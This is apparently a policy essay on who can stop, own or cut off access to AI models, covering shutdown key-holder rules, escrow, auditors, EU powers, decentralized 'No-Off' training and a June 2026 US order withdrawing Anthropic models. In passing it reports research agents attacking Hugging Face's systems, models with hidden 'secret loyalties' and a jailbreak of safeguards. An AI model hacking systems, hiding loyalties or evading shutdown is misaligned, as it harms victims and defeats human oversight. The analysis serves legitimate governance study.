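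Restarting also needs its own rule, or a single compromised holder could switch the assistant back on after the others had stopped it. The company could let one holder stop the assistant but require two to agree to restart it. This would be safer than a stop that expires after 48 hours unless a second holder extends it, because a dangerous system could then come back on by itself if two holders were absent.

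Another design makes the system stop unless people act. It might need a new permission every day, signed by two of the three holders, so it would stop if the holders disappeared. It would also be down by accident 0.73% of the time, or a little under three days a year, compared with about 18 days if the founder alone gave permission.

None of these rules guarantees that a change is good. In 2020 intruders put malicious code into an update that the software company SolarWinds then signed and sent out, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Key holders can't read terabytes of weights, so they would sign a hash of the new version and rely on someone's tests. Requiring three honest holders to sign would add little protection if they all relied on the founder's tests.

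### When the holders fail together

The calculation also assumed that the holders become unavailable independently. Suppose instead that a single event, such as a war or a phone network failure, puts all three out of reach 1% of the time, while each holder's total unavailability stays at 5%. The failure rate for a rule requiring two of the three holders then roughly doubles, from 0.73% to about 1.5%. For a rule requiring any one of them, it rises about 80-fold, from 0.0125% to 1%, because that rule fails only when all three are unavailable at once.

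Shared compromise has a similar effect. If one government could force all three holders to cooperate, and did so 0.5% of the time, the risk of wrongful use under the two-of-three rule would rise from 0.12% to nearly 0.6%. Three holders who always fail together are no better than one, and three employees who share a company, a building and a boss may be close to that.

The internet's address system relies on a master key, which a small group uses at ceremonies four times a year. At least three of seven trusted volunteers normally have to attend with the keys to their safe deposit boxes. In April 2020 the pandemic kept most of them at home at the same time. Several had sent their keys to staff at the organisation that looks after the system, who held the ceremony without them and produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three. This was sensible, but it gave one organisation control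 of more of the keys.

### Nobody can stop what they don't know about

Only OpenAI could shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to OpenAI's technical report.

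An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate one of its tests, and on 20 July it found evidence that its agents might have carried out the attack. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* dates the first communication between the companies about the hack to around then, and OpenAI's public announcement to 21 July. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with the main research model's family was shut down. It stopped training and running the model and its derivatives on 25 July, then found another checkpoint from the family and shut it down on 29 July.

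OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until nine days after it started, and was still finding things to shut down nine days after that. Hugging Face knew about the attack first, but it couldn't shut the agents down and didn't know who could.

Better key rules don't help much with this. If *m* is the chance that nobody notices the danger in time and *f* is the chance that the key holders then can't act, the total chance of failure is

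*m* + (1 − *m*)*f*

When *m* is 20%, a shutdown fails 24% of the time with a single key holder, 20.6% if two of three must act, and still 20.01% if any one of the three can act. Once the company has a few reliable key holders, it would do better to spend its money on monitoring and on a way for victims to reach someone who can stop the system.

### Escrow and succession

Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves in case a vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining its product. The vendor deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if either happens. For the energy supplier's assistant, the deposit would include the weights, the code that runs them and instructions for changing and stopping the model. It would also need to include a replacement signing key, or a way to make the machines accept one.

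A deposit can fail if the founder deposits last year's version, forgets a file or leaves out a step she considers obvious. The makers of Fogbank would have left out the impurity, because they didn't know it mattered. The only good test is for someone else to build a working assistant from the deposit without her help, and to do so again after major updates. Even then, the supplier needs machines that can run the model and staff who know how to run it.

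The agent also needs to know when to release the deposit. Bankruptcy is easy to establish, but a founder who refuses to fix a fault may deny it exists. The customer may then have to go to court while the faulty assistant keeps paying refunds. An escrow agent is another target for thieves. The company could reduce that risk by giving one agent the encrypted weights and splitting the decryption key among others.

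Escrow works poorly for AI systems that cannot be copied, although they need it most. If the founder has promised that only one copy will ever exist, depositing the weights breaks that promise. If the weights are settings that work only on one particular analog chip, the only useful things to deposit are documents, spare parts and the right to enter the building.

A succession plan covers some of what escrow can't. It names the people who take over and gives them the authority to act, and the founder can teach them what she never wrote down. Her deputy might stop and restart the assistant twice a year without her in the room. This helps if she dies or falls ill, but much less if she refuses, because she can usually cancel the plan. It may also make abuse worse if she picks a successor for loyalty. Mowshowitz requested a plan of this kind when asking that someone outside Anthropic take over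 its stored weights if the company disappeared.

### Auditors and inspectors

Outside auditors could look for failures that a creator has reason to hide. Barnett recommends that governments protect employees who speak out and require AI companies to report capabilities and incidents. He also suggests outside audits, staff interviews and permanent on-site inspectors like those of America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An on-site inspector might have asked about an odd alert days before a company chose to tell anyone.

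The experiments on secret loyalties suggest that auditors need the training data and enough access to look inside the network, since conversations alone revealed almost nothing. The creator may object that this access exposes trade secrets or makes theft easier, and both objections have some merit. Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them and can decline to hire them again.

An auditor who finds a secret loyalty can only report it, unless they also hold a key. Under the any-one rule for stopping, a resident inspector would be a natural third key holder. The company would then have to accept that the inspector might occasionally stop the assistant by mistake, at a cost of £2 million each time on the figures above.

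### Public powers to order a stop

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal authority over companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission can ask a provider for documents and information by a deadline (Article 91). Its AI Office can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code (Article 92). The Commission can also ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it (Article 93).

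The AI Office has been able to request these measures since 2 August 2026. Although these are called requests, providers that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request, which is reasonable for a dispute about documentation but slow if a model is attacking somebody's servers.

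The Commission has authority but none of the other three things a creator may hold. It can order the founder to withdraw the assistant, but it depends on her to do it. If she has died, the order goes to a company that may not have the password. If she is alive, she may refuse because she decides that a fine would cost less than complying. A company with a turnover of £1,000 million would risk a fine of £30 million, whereas in the earlier example it would lose £200 million if a shutdown destroyed its only copy.

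The powers also concern the European market, so a company could withdraw a model from customers and still use it internally or sell it elsewhere. The Hugging Face attack mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so withdrawal from the market would have been the wrong remedy. A recall also can't reach weights that people have already downloaded and moved somewhere else.

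A government that held one of the stop keys could stop the model without relying on the creator. That would suit people who trust the government more than the company. Others would fear that officials might stop a model to silence criticism or help a domestic competitor, so it matters that the other two key holders could restart it without the government's agreement.

Barnett also points out that stopping AI may become politically harder as people come to depend on it at work and at home. They will immediately notice the disruption from stopping it, while the danger may not be visible until later. AI companies will also have money and reasons to lobby against restrictions. A legal power that officials could have used early on may therefore become too unpopular to use.

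### A model that nobody can switch off

Some people would rather an AI system had no controller than only one. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that thousands of people train a model together on their own machines. Each contributor would own a share of the model in proportion to the computing they provided. A share would entitle its owner to use the model or sell access to it.

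The model would have to be impossible to extract. If anyone could take the full weights, they could run them more cheaply in a data centre, and the contributors' shares would be worthless. The network would therefore divide the model into pieces and constantly copy them, storing each piece on several machines. No person or group should be able to assemble a working copy outside the network with less computing than it would take to train the model again.

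Long works at Pluralis Research, which is developing this approach, and acknowledges that it doesn't exist yet. Researchers have demonstrated many of the ingredients separately, such as training over ordinary internet connections and training that survives when machines drop out. Nobody has combined them at the scale of a leading model or found an efficient way to prove that a contributor did the work honestly. Long expects large networks to form because payment attracts contributors. Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, some 70 times as much as 350,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Mining machines can't train neural networks, though, so the comparison shows how strongly payment can motivate people, not how much useful hardware is available.

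In Long's own view, the biggest risk is the "No-Off Problem". A company can cut the power to its servers, but a network keeps running the model as long as enough machines stay connected. Contributors have a reason to stay because they earn money from a successful model. A persuasive enough model might even recruit new contributors.

Long writes that all participants would have to withdraw within a short time. That may overstate the difficulty, because a model split into pieces cannot run if any piece is lost. If a model had 100 pieces, each on 20 machines, and a random half of the machines left at once, the chance of losing at least one piece would be only about 1 in 10,000. If 80% left, the chance would be 69%, and if 90% left, a loss would be almost certain. But if the machines left over several weeks, the remaining ones could copy the endangered pieces to new machines, and the model would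 survive. Opponents would therefore need to persuade most participants to leave, or disconnect them, quickly and in many countries at once.

A government might also be able to stop such a model during training by sabotaging it. If the network checks contributions only occasionally and requires a deposit that contributors lose for bad work, the government could join many times, submit harmful updates and accept losing its deposits. Perfect checks would make the network more trustworthy but would also prevent this sabotage. Long thinks the only remaining option might then be physical, such as disrupting communications.

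Long nevertheless argues that Protocol Learning would be safer overall than control by a few companies, because the data and methods would be public, no single company would profit from a race, and nobody could take the weights away and remove the safeguards. Protocol Learning does deal with several of the four failures. A network can keep running after its founder dies, and it is hard to threaten thousands of contributors at once. A secret loyalty would be harder to hide in public training data, although not impossible.

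But contributors who want to keep earning can refuse to stop the model, and no court can overrule them all. Protocol Learning makes it hard for any small group to change the model, which is good. It makes stopping the model equally hard, though by the figures above a small group should be able to do that easily. The designers could give a few outsiders keys that pause the network. They would then have to prevent contributors from installing software that ignores the keys, and buyers would have to accept that somebody can switch off what they own.

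### Can anyone own such a system?

In *Unownability of AI*, Yampolskiy questions whether a creator's legal authority over an advanced AI has any basis. He argues that to own something intangible, a person must be able to show that they control it. Control requires people to predict and understand what the system does, and he considers both impossible for AI at or above human level. He adds that such a system may rewrite itself until it no longer matches its owner's description, that someone can steal and disguise it, and that if it became a legal person, owning it would be a form of slavery. He concludes that claims to own an advanced AI are unwarranted, though he leaves the legal question to each country.

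Yampolskiy argues that a less intelligent agent can't foresee every decision of a more intelligent one, because if it could, it would be at least as intelligent. At most, this shows that people can't foresee every decision. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, and can stop playing. A developer with a spare copy of a system can also give the copy the same task and see what it does before she lets the original act. She won't learn how the world will respond, but she will learn a lot about the system's behaviour. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore stronger for a system that nobody can copy.

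His points about theft support the opposite conclusion. It is hard to prove who owns a file that a thief has copied and altered. An uncopyable machine is more like a painting, because it is in one place and everyone can see who has it.

The weakest step is the first, that ownership requires control. People own horses that throw them and shares in companies whose managers ignore them, and someone whose car is stolen still owns it. Ownership is mostly a set of rights against other people, such as the right to exclude them, to sell the thing and to decide who may use it. The founder could have all of these rights over a system whose decisions she can't predict. But her ownership wouldn't make the system safer, just as a board's authority doesn't help if nobody has the password.

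Yampolskiy's stated purpose is to find someone responsible when AI does harm, and the law can do that without settling who owns the AI. English law makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for much of the damage it does, even if somebody else owns it. Under the AI Act, requests and fines likewise go to a model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. If lack of control ended responsibility as well as ownership, a developer could escape blame by building an AI it couldn't control.

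## What happens to users and governments when one party controls access?

Most people who depend on a leading AI model do not control access to it. For example, an energy supplier that uses a model to answer customers' questions sends each one to the AI company's servers, and gets answers only as long as the AI company accepts its requests. This is an ordinary way to sell software, and it is also one of the main ways to keep a dangerous model under control.

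### Using a model without holding it

The researcher Toby Shevlane called this arrangement "structured access" in a 2022 paper of that name. The developer keeps the weights and lets other people use the model, usually over the internet. Shevlane wanted to allow a model's safe uses while preventing its dangerous ones. To do this, the developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by altering or reverse-engineering the model. Both are much easier if the model runs on the developer's own servers.

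Each request from the energy supplier carries a code that identifies the supplier's account. The AI company checks the account and runs the model. It may also filter the question beforehand and the answer afterwards, and it can keep a record of the exchange. Because the company can change any of these steps at any time, it can monitor customers, restrict them, and update or withdraw the model.

In June 2026 Anthropic sold two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, for defence. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous hacking help. Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past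 the safeguards. If customers had held the weights, they could have removed the safeguards themselves, and Anthropic couldn't have kept the two products separate.

If Fable had turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic could have withdrawn it from every user within hours. But a provider withdraws a dangerous model by blocking requests to its servers, and it can cut off a dependent customer the same way. The customer is no better off when there is a good reason for the cutoff, and someone other than the provider may make the decision.

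### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told American officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called the government. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1pm Eastern time officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

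At 5:21pm Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main passage, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before providing either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. By about 10pm users had lost access to Fable.

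This was formally a licence requirement rather than a ban, though it had the same effect as a ban for anyone waiting on a licence. Schneier wrote that the government had classified Fable as a dangerous munition, but Lutnick used rules that cover civilian technology a foreign military could use for intelligence.

The order covered foreigners, but Americans lost access too. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so Anthropic couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It would have had to know each user's nationality. An American address or bank card doesn't establish that, and employees from a dozen countries may share one company account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it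 switched both models off for everyone. With a few months' notice, it might have built passport checks for business customers, and many Americans could have kept using the models.

The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. Security teams lost Mythos, which they had been using to find flaws before attackers did, and more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose automated work stopped halfway through a task. Buying the models through a different company didn't help, because the duty fell on Anthropic and the models disappeared from the big cloud platforms at the same time. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers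 still had some AI to use but lost quality and time.

Lawyers weren't sure the government could do this. The Harvard Law Review pointed out that it was unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's question. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. No court had to decide the question because Anthropic complied.

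### How long it lasted, and on what terms it ended

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The controls on Fable stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

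News reports give different lengths for the episode. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts it at two weeks, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* at roughly three. The dates in the letters and in Anthropic's posts allow a more exact count:

| What stopped | From | Until | Length |
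|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 for approved American organisations | 12 June | Approval on 26 June, service by 30 June | 14 to 18 days |
| Freedom to offer Fable 5 without a licence | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
| Fable 5 on Anthropic's own services | 12 June | 1 July | 19 days |
| Fable 5 on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds | 12 June | No date announced on 30 June | Probably longer |

Customers had access to Fable for only three days, so few can have depended on it heavily. The same order against a model that had been on sale for a year would have done far more damage.

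Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the system passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In negotiations that did not include its customers, Anthropic promised the government early access to test powerful new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in writing a voluntary standard for the industry.

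### Was there a good reason?

Officials gave their reasons to journalists rather than in the letter. One worry was that Chinese users might access or distil the model, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

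Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave that last task to eight other models, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had only asked what ordinary defenders would ask.

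Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government hasn't published any evidence against it. If it is right, the order removed very little danger, because anyone could do the same things with models that stayed on sale. The officials have a better argument about what might have happened next, since someone had found a gap in the safeguards within three days of the release, and the same safeguards restricted access to Mythos-level hacking ability. Distillation was also a reasonable worry, given the thousands of fraudulent accounts Anthropic had reported in February. But a rule about nationality does little to stop people who lie about who they are, and this one kept them out only because Anthropic had to shut everyone out.

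The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, so the shutdown was reversible. By the calculation in an earlier section, such a shutdown needs only weak evidence of danger. That calculation assumed that whoever orders the stop counts all the harm from the downtime, but the officials bore almost none of it. If they counted only a tenth, they would have stopped the model at a 0.02% chance of disaster, when the right threshold was 0.2%. A government that ignores harm to users will stop a model too early. Developers make the opposite mistake, stopping too late, when they ignore harm to outsiders.

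Schneier objected to the whole approach because he sees the problem as the steady rise in what AI can do, not any one model. He argued that banning the leading model only delays things until its rivals catch up. A delay would be worthwhile if countries used it to agree on what to do, but he sees no body that could arrange this. He wants public money for open models with a known origin, and for open-source harnesses that trade some power for safety. His point about delay is hard to dispute, though 18 days was enough for Anthropic to close one gap and agree to earlier testing. The government might have got both without switching anything off if it had been willing to wait a few weeks.

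Nobody outside the government could tell what would end the restriction. In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer deciding whether to wait or rebuild its software needed the same answers. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but says they should do so through a clear and fair process set out in law.

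### When the provider has its own reasons

Companies also withdraw access for commercial reasons, usually with more warning. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a program that helps people write code, after SpaceX bought Cursor. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, giving 76 days' notice. SpaceX makes Grok, a competitor to ChatGPT, so continuing would have meant supplying a rival.

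Cursor is fairly well placed to cope because it already offers models from several companies, and its new owner makes models too. A start-up with the same 76 days and only one supplier would have to choose a new model, rewrite its instructions, test them and explain to its customers why the product behaved differently. It might manage this in 76 days, but not if the news came without warning at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

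The most common kind of withdrawal is retirement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many people complained. It removed GPT-4o again in February 2026. Some of the people who complained missed the old model's personality, and the new model's better benchmark scores didn't make up for the loss. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. This gives businesses time to switch, but it doesn't help someone who wants that particular model, because the company still has the weights and isn't obliged to run them.

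### Which parts can a user replace?

Besides the AI company, the energy supplier depends on the company whose data centre runs the model, the company that designed the chips and the company that made them. Each of these companies answers to a government. The times below are rough guesses for a competent, medium-sized business.

| Layer | Possible replacement | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Another company's model, or an open-weight model | Hours if already set up and tested, otherwise weeks or months |
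| Cloud company | Another cloud, or the supplier's own machines | Days to months |
| Chips | Existing chips keep working, but few companies make good ones | Months for a small order, many years for a new industry |
| Provider's home government | A provider under a different government | As fast as changing provider, if a suitable one exists |

A replacement helps only if it doesn't depend on whatever failed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page about a later version of the model, lists it on three large clouds as well as Anthropic's own platform. Accounts on all four would protect a customer well against a fire at Amazon, but not against an order to Anthropic. Moving to OpenAI would have protected the customer against a quarrel between Anthropic and the government, but not against government restrictions that also applied to OpenAI. On 26 June, the day Lutnick let some organisations have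 Mythos back, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Countries make the same mistake on a larger scale. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid American clouds and fills it with American chips has mostly replaced its dependence on cloud providers with dependence on chipmakers. This is still some progress, because a chipmaker can refuse to sell new chips but normally can't switch off the ones it has sold.

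Even the two leading countries depend on others. The most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, and those factories need machines from one Dutch company. This gives Taiwan and the Netherlands something to bargain with that other smaller countries lack.

### A strategy for countries that can't build their own

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national defence, and their main example is the Anthropic order. Attackers can use stolen accounts or open-weight models regardless of the law, so a country cut off from the best models could have to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks with weaker AI. Training a single leading model may cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, so they recommend six cheaper measures instead.

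The first option is to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. These cost little, but they are hard to trust because the other side can quickly break them. For years the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite system despite having been America's ally for half a century.

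Guarantees also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates got a framework for a huge AI campus with American chips, and in return accepted limits on its cooperation with China. Such limits conflict with another of Woodward and Rogoyski's recommendations, that organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries. In practice that means one American and one Chinese supplier, so a country may have to give up one to get a guarantee from the other.

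The second measure is to run models on computers inside the country, at least for government and essential services. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The third is to keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback, with the weights stored locally, and to practise switching to it. Adapting one to a national language should cost less than $10 million.

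Storing a model's weights costs much less than running it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its open-weight model Kimi K3. At the rate used earlier for older chips, $2 an hour each, one installation would cost about $1.1 million a year, and K3 may need more expensive chips. An organisation that had the weights but no chips would have to rent them during a crisis, when others would be trying to do the same.

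Whether a fallback is worth the money depends on what a withdrawal would cost. Suppose the energy supplier's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, which staff could handle for £4 each. A 19-day outage would then cost £760,000, and a fallback that handled 80% of the conversations would save £608,000. Keeping that fallback ready for £300,000 a year would pay off only if such outages happened at least once every two years. The supplier would do better to set up an account with a second AI company and test it occasionally. For a group of hospitals that would lose £1 million a day, the same £300,000 would be worthwhile even if such outages happened only once in 50 years.

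The fourth measure is to share computers with neighbouring countries, as the European Union already does with supercomputers. This lets small countries afford a bigger machine than any could buy alone. But the host country's government could cut off the others, much as Washington did. The partners would also need to agree beforehand on who gets priority when everyone needs the machine at once, because agreement will be hardest to reach at that point.

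Woodward and Rogoyski's last two measures are to train and keep skilled people and to get basic computer security right. These are probably their most convincing proposals. The AI-assisted attacks reported so far have mostly used old weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software. Woodward and Rogoyski think that fixing those weaknesses in essential services almost certainly buys more protection today than spending the same money on training a model. This advice is still sound if they are wrong about everything else, for example if governments never repeat the June order.

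Britain is trying most of these measures. It increased its public AI computing power about tenfold within a year, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model for release in late 2026. But Isambard-AI, the computer it is using, draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training one leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can buy a decent fallback, but it still lost access to Fable along with everyone else.

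All of this generalises from a single episode that lasted less than three weeks, as Woodward and Rogoyski admit. They expect governments to use the power again because it worked once, and because an executive order of 2 June, ten days before the directive, had already called for a standing process to review models before release. That seems likely, though regular reviews might also make sudden withdrawals rarer.

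### The price of a fallback nobody can switch off

The June order made open-weight models more attractive. CEPA, a foreign-policy research group, reported that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers, and argued that open models are appealing partly because no country can suddenly ban them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that countries may turn to Chinese AI.

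Open-weight models are only a partial safeguard, because governments can restrict access to them too. By late July there were reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, which worried American start-ups enough that a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the government. China could also stop its companies from publishing their next models. A government can close a download site or forbid its own companies to use a model, so a dependent country may find that both its main supplier and its fallback are subject to decisions in Washington. But no government can easily disable a copy already on someone else's computer, which is why Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep the weights themselves and not rely on a company that hosts them.

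A stored copy of a model is a reliable fallback because nobody else can withdraw it, but that also means the developer cannot recall it if it has a flaw. When Amazon reported a jailbreak, Anthropic could put a new classifier in front of every Fable user at once. If 500 hospitals ran an open-weight model on their own machines, a similar fix would work only at the hospitals where a technician had installed it.

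The hospitals would also have to do work that a provider normally does, such as watching for misuse, updating the filters, testing the model for hidden behaviour and deciding when to turn it off. A small hospital that can't do this may be safer with a provider that might cut it off, as long as it can keep treating patients if that happens. A stored fallback model that seemed excellent in 2026 may be poor protection against the attackers of 2028, so somebody also has to choose, test and install a replacement every year or so.

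A country could recover some of the lost control by requiring operators of essential services to register their local models, install urgent fixes by a deadline and name a person who can shut them down at any hour. Its regulator could then order a recall and check that it had happened. This would work for hospitals and power companies, which the regulator can find, but not for anyone who downloaded the same weights without telling anyone.
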